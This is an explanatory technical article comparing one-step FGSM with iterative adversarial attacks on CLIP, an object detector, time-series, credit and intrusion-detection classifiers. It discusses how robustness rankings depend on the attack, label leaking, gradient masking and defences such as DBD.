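The same MobileNet shows how success rates can rank networks in the wrong order of robustness. Carlini and Wagner's attack can require the wrong class to lead by a fixed margin in logits. When Su and colleagues set this margin to 40, the success rate on the MobileNet dropped to nearly zero. Logit ranges differ between networks, so a margin of 40 may be easy to reach on one and almost impossible on another, regardless of how close the inputs are to the decision boundaries.

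### One network, six lists of classes

Most image classifiers have a fixed set of labels, which makes it hard to separate the network's effect on attack success rates from the effect of the classes. CLIP makes this easier because the user can change the classes by writing new phrases, such as "a photo of a beagle", without changing the network. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for each phrase. The logit for each class is the cosine similarity between the image's list and the phrase's list, divided by a constant called the temperature.

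Liu and colleagues used FGSM on six datasets to attack two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and the other with a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Their main PGD attacks changed each pixel by at most 1/255 for the ResNet and 4/255 for the transformer, on a 0 to 1 scale. The figures below assume that FGSM used the same limits, and the success rates are calculated from the accuracies.

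| Images | Classes | ResNet-50, clean | After FGSM | Success rate | ViT-B/32, clean | After FGSM | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 100 | 89.1% | 49.6% | 44% | 93.3% | 47.2% | 49% |
| Textures | 47 | 48.5% | 16.6% | 66% | 49.9% | 12.9% | 74% |
| Human actions | 101 | 59.7% | 13.9% | 77% | 63.6% | 9.7% | 85% |
| Pet breeds | 37 | 85.0% | 11.1% | 87% | 86.6% | 7.1% | 92% |
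| Flowers | 102 | 65.9% | 6.2% | 91% | 67.0% | 3.7% | 94% |
| Aircraft models | 100 | 19.6% | 0.3% | 98% | 20.6% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Average | | 61.3% | 16.3% | 73% | 63.5% | 13.5% | 79% |

Ranking the datasets by success rate gives the same order for both networks, and the three with the highest rates are those whose classes look most alike. The number of classes doesn't explain the order, because objects and aircraft both have 100 classes but are at opposite ends. Clean accuracy doesn't explain it either, because CLIP is much better at pet breeds than at textures but loses more of its correct answers on pets. Kurakin and colleagues suspected that many FGSM errors on ImageNet were confusions between similar breeds of dog. These results are consistent with that, although Liu and colleagues don't report which wrong labels CLIP gave.

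The differences almost disappeared with Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's iterative attack. Using cross-entropy and the same caps, it succeeded at least 97% of the time on every dataset and for both networks. Nearly all the object photographs could therefore be misclassified after a perturbation within the cap, but FGSM found such a perturbation for only about half of them. A single step may work better among look-alike classes because several class boundaries are close, and crossing any of them is enough.

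### Architecture or training?

FGSM had a slightly higher success rate on the transformer than on the ResNet, but the attacker could change each pixel by four times as much. The small gain could reflect a plateau like the one on Inception v3, or it could mean that a single step works less well on the transformer than on the ResNet. These figures are consistent with both explanations.

Liu and colleagues also ran one test with the same cap, ε = 1/255, for all their networks. It was a 100-step PGD attack that used predicted labels.

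| CLIP version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.3% | 5.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.5% | 3.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.5% | 2.9% |

Most of the ResNet's remaining 5.9% accuracy probably comes from mistakes that the predicted-label attack corrected, so its small advantage probably doesn't reflect robustness. Auto-PGD with true labels left it only 0.6% accuracy at the same cap. None of the three architectures gave meaningful protection against a change of one level per pixel value.

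Training had a visible effect on robustness. In *AGFT*, the CLIP model trained on adversarial images with PMG-AFT at the chosen learning rate had 59.23% clean accuracy and 41.66% under attack, so it kept about 70% of its correct answers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ordinary CLIP kept almost none at the smallest cap an 8-bit image allows, whether it used a convolutional network or a transformer. The tests differ, so comparing the two results doesn't show exactly how much the training helped. Wang and colleagues also observed that newer ResNet weights are more robust than older ones with the same architecture, which suggests that training matters.

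The ranking also depended on the attack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left the ResNet with 26.6% accuracy and the transformer with 8.4%. FGSM left the transformer with a higher accuracy, 13.5%, but Square Attack needed up to 5,000 queries per image. Under these caps, the two networks were about equally fragile to FGSM, while the transformer was much more fragile to Square Attack.

Attack success is harder to measure on models that answer questions in words. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD but not FGSM against LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP image encoder. At ε = 2/255, the model's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 80.4%. It was still 51.4% at ε = 255/255, which lets an attacker replace the image with any other. Either the attack was weak or the model could answer many of the questions without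 seeing the image. The scoring was also lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer or formed part of one.

### When one step beats AutoAttack

The usual ranking of attacks changed against two defended versions of CLIP. The attacker had the weights of ordinary CLIP but didn't know about the defence. R-TPT adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each incoming image. DBD, Liu and colleagues' own defence, makes 31 altered copies of the image by cropping, blurring, compressing or adding noise, and measures which way the copies shift CLIP's internal description of the image. If the shifts point in a similar direction, DBD treats the image as adversarial and moves the description further that way.

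The table gives average accuracy on the six datasets, for attacks computed on the ordinary ResNet-50 version.

| Attack | No defence | R-TPT | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.3% | 49.0% | 75.6% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 0.6% | 52.5% | 63.8% |
| AutoAttack | 0.2% | 52.5% | 63.8% |

FGSM was the weakest of these three attacks against ordinary CLIP but the strongest against R-TPT. This was also true against R-TPT on ViT-B/32, where accuracy was 39.8% under FGSM and 43.2% under AutoAttack. The attacks were generated without access to the defence, so this is a form of transfer. The result fits Kurakin and colleagues' suggestion that iterative attacks overfit to the network that supplies the gradient.

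DBD's accuracy after FGSM is higher than CLIP's clean accuracy of 61.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's use of true labels, which leaves information about the correct class in the perturbation. This is another form of label leaking, but here the defence extracts the label without having trained on adversarial images. Their Caltech101 tests support this explanation. Under PGD, DBD reached 99.39% when the attack used true labels, well above CLIP's clean accuracy on that dataset, but 94.12% when it used predicted labels, which is close to the clean accuracy.

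The FGSM figure also overstates how well DBD would work in practice, because Liu and colleagues doubled the size of DBD's corrective shift for FGSM images, and a real defender wouldn't know which attack to expect. When the attacker knew about DBD and ran 100-step PGD through the whole defence at ε = 4/255, accuracy on Caltech101 fell to 1.29%.

### A detector with no single label

Self-driving systems need to find several objects in one picture. Al Islam and El-Wakeel attacked YOLOv8n, a small object detector that outputs a set of boxes, each with a label such as "vehicle" or "stop sign", instead of one label for the whole image. They had trained it on images from a robot car driving through a model town. An untargeted attack raises the training loss, which sums the errors in the boxes' positions and labels, so a single step has to act on both kinds of error at once.

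Recall and precision replace accuracy here. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are right. The results at ε = 0.04 were as follows.

| | Clean | FGSM | PGD, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

If the attacks revealed no new objects, FGSM hid about 32% of the objects that the detector had found on clean images, and iterating with PGD raised this to 78%.

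The attacks rank differently by false detections. For every 100 real objects, the clean detector finds 68, and its precision of 0.73 means that it also reports about 25 false ones. The false detections rise to about 75 after FGSM and 53 after PGD. These counts are approximate because the calculation treats the published averages as if they came from one pool of objects, but they suggest that FGSM caused more false detections while PGD hid more real objects. Which attack is stronger against a car's detector depends on whether it is more dangerous to brake unnecessarily or to miss a vehicle.

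### Time series: the ranking reverses

Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same in a two-class task, because there is only one wrong label. Baronov and colleagues tested three such tasks, whose inputs are short sequences of 144 to 235 measurements. PowerCons contains household electricity use, GunPoint hand movements, and Strawberry readings from fruit purées.

They trained an LSTM, which reads the values in order and keeps a memory; PatchTST, a transformer that reads short stretches of the series; and ResCNN, a convolutional network. The values of ε ranged from 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data, measured in standard deviations if they normalised in the usual way. The table gives the fooling rates for FGSM and for a ten-step version.

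| Data | Attack | LSTM | PatchTST | ResCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | FGSM | 36.1% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| PowerCons | Ten steps | 11.3% | 67.4% | 88.7% |
| GunPoint | FGSM | 53.3% | 87.6% | 6.4% |
| GunPoint | Ten steps | 82.0% | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| Strawberry | FGSM | 82.4% | 62.9% | 22.7% |
| Strawberry | Ten steps | 87.3% | 89.3% | 96.9% |

On GunPoint and Strawberry, ResCNN resisted FGSM far better than the other two networks, but under the ten-step attack it was the most fragile on all three datasets. GunPoint has only 150 test series, but random variation can't explain the difference between 6.4% and 98.9%. These networks had no adversarial training, so a one-step test can badly overstate robustness even for undefended networks.

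The LSTM on PowerCons is the exception in the other direction, because ten steps fooled it less often than one. A small peak in the loss near the original series could cause this, since small steps may stop at the peak while a full step passes over it. Baronov and colleagues didn't test the cause. They report that both attacks often leave visible jagged noise. A sign step moves each reading up or down regardless of its neighbours, which makes the change easier to spot in a smooth signal than in a photograph.

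### Credit records: little gained from more steps

On the credit records, single-step FGSM was nearly as effective as ten-step PGD against Baviskar's network, which has two hidden layers. Both attacks used ε = 0.05.

| | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| AUC | 0.735 | 0.658 | 0.658 |

The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random borrower who repays, so random guessing would score 0.5. It is useful here because accuracy can make a poor model look good when one outcome is much more common than the other. If four in five borrowers repaid, a model that always predicted repayment would be 80% accurate.

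PGD's success rate was 8.6%, compared with 7.0% for FGSM, and both reduced AUC by almost the same amount. We would expect this if the network's loss is close to linear over such a short step, as it is for the logistic regression on 3s and 7s.

### Features that an attacker can't change freely

An attack can change each pixel of an image independently, but a borrower can't alter a date of birth, and a bank would notice a changed account age. Baviskar describes an optional correction that replaces each altered record with the nearest plausible one. The published figures don't make clear how much this correction limited the attack.

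For a two-class linear model, the effect of fixed features is easy to calculate. Only the features that the attacker can change contribute to the drop in the score, so the smallest successful step becomes

ε* = s(x) / (sum of |wᵢ| over the changeable features).

If the fixed features carry half the total weight, ε* doubles. FGSM with the fixed entries set to zero is still the best possible attack, because the remaining features can move independently.

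Links between features cause a harder problem. For example, a record of network traffic may list the bytes sent, the bytes received and their total. A sign step may lower the first two and raise the third, which produces a record that no real connection could create. The best attack that keeps the total correct is therefore not the sign step. Some features, such as the number of login attempts, must also be whole numbers.

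In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) used FGSM to alter only the changeable features of network records. They computed the step on a neural network that labels traffic as normal or malicious, then tested several kinds of classifier. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100.

| Classifier | NSL-KDD, clean | After FGSM | UNSW-NB15, clean | After FGSM |
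|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.9 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| Logistic regression | 76.7 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 72.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.1 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

The attack barely affected the neural network, and the nearest-neighbour classifier scored higher after it. An F1 score can rise because the attack failed or because the altered test set contains a different mix of traffic, so F1 scores can't be converted to success rates. There was also no unrestricted attack for comparison, so the results don't show how much the fixed features protected the classifiers.

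elShehaby and Matrawy give the attacker of an intrusion detector much more freedom, and call this assumption unrealistic themselves. They tested about 2,200 configurations of networks with one to five hidden layers and 12 to 123 input features. FGSM generally succeeded less often than PGD and another iterative attack, and all three succeeded more often on deeper networks. More features usually helped the attacker too, as the argument about many small changes predicts, although at some values of ε networks with 12 features were more fragile than those with 30.

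The preferred design has one hidden layer of rectified linear units and uses 30 features. At ε = 0.5, which is half a standard deviation for the numeric features, the average attack success rate against it was below 30%. The rate exceeded 50% against deeper networks that used all the features, even though they were adversarially trained. The networks differ in both depth and number of features, and the comparison includes no adversarially trained version of the small network, so it doesn't show that the design can replace adversarial training.

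A bigger problem is that the study attributes the success of rectified linear units to gradient masking, because these units pass back a gradient of exactly zero for negative inputs. Masking makes the decision boundary harder to find using gradients but doesn't move it farther from the inputs, as the adversarially trained Inception networks showed. All the attacks in the study relied on gradients, so some of the measured robustness might disappear under an attack that doesn't use them.

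In intrusion detection, a malicious sender gains nothing when the detector flags normal traffic as malicious, so the useful success rate counts only malicious records that the detector caught before the attack and missed afterward. An average over both classes could be high even if few malicious records got through.

### The results side by side

The table lists the results for which researchers published figures for both a one-step and an iterative attack. The CLIP rows use Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and the time series rows give the range over three datasets.

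| System | Classes | ε | What the percentages count | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 37 to 102 | 1/255 of the pixel range | Correct answers lost | 73% | 99% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 37 to 102 | 4/255 of the pixel range | Correct answers lost | 79% | 99.7% |
| YOLOv8n detector | Several | 0.04 of the pixel range | Detected objects lost | 32% | 78% |
| LSTM, time series | 2 | 0.3 to 0.4, normalised | Predictions changed | 36–82% | 11–87% |
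| PatchTST, time series | 2 | 0.3 to 0.4, normalised | Predictions changed | 38–88% | 67–97% |
| ResCNN, time series | 2 | 0.3 to 0.4, normalised | Predictions changed | 6–38% | 89–99% |
| Credit model | 2 | 0.05 standard deviations | Correct answers lost | 7.0% | 8.6% |

By these measures, the iterative attack did more damage than FGSM in every case except the LSTM on PowerCons. The size of the difference is hard to predict from the FGSM result. FGSM had success rates below 10% against both the credit model and ResCNN on GunPoint, but iteration added less than 2 percentage points for the credit model and more than 90 for ResCNN.

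The two-class systems have both the lowest and the highest FGSM success rates in the table, so having only two classes didn't protect a classifier. The gap between FGSM and the iterative attack could be large even when ε was small. With ε at one pixel level, CLIP's ResNet-50 lost another quarter of its correct answers to the iterative attack.

The credit model is the only system for which both figures are low, possibly because the step was small. When Baviskar doubled ε to 0.10, PGD reduced the AUC to about 0.56, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.
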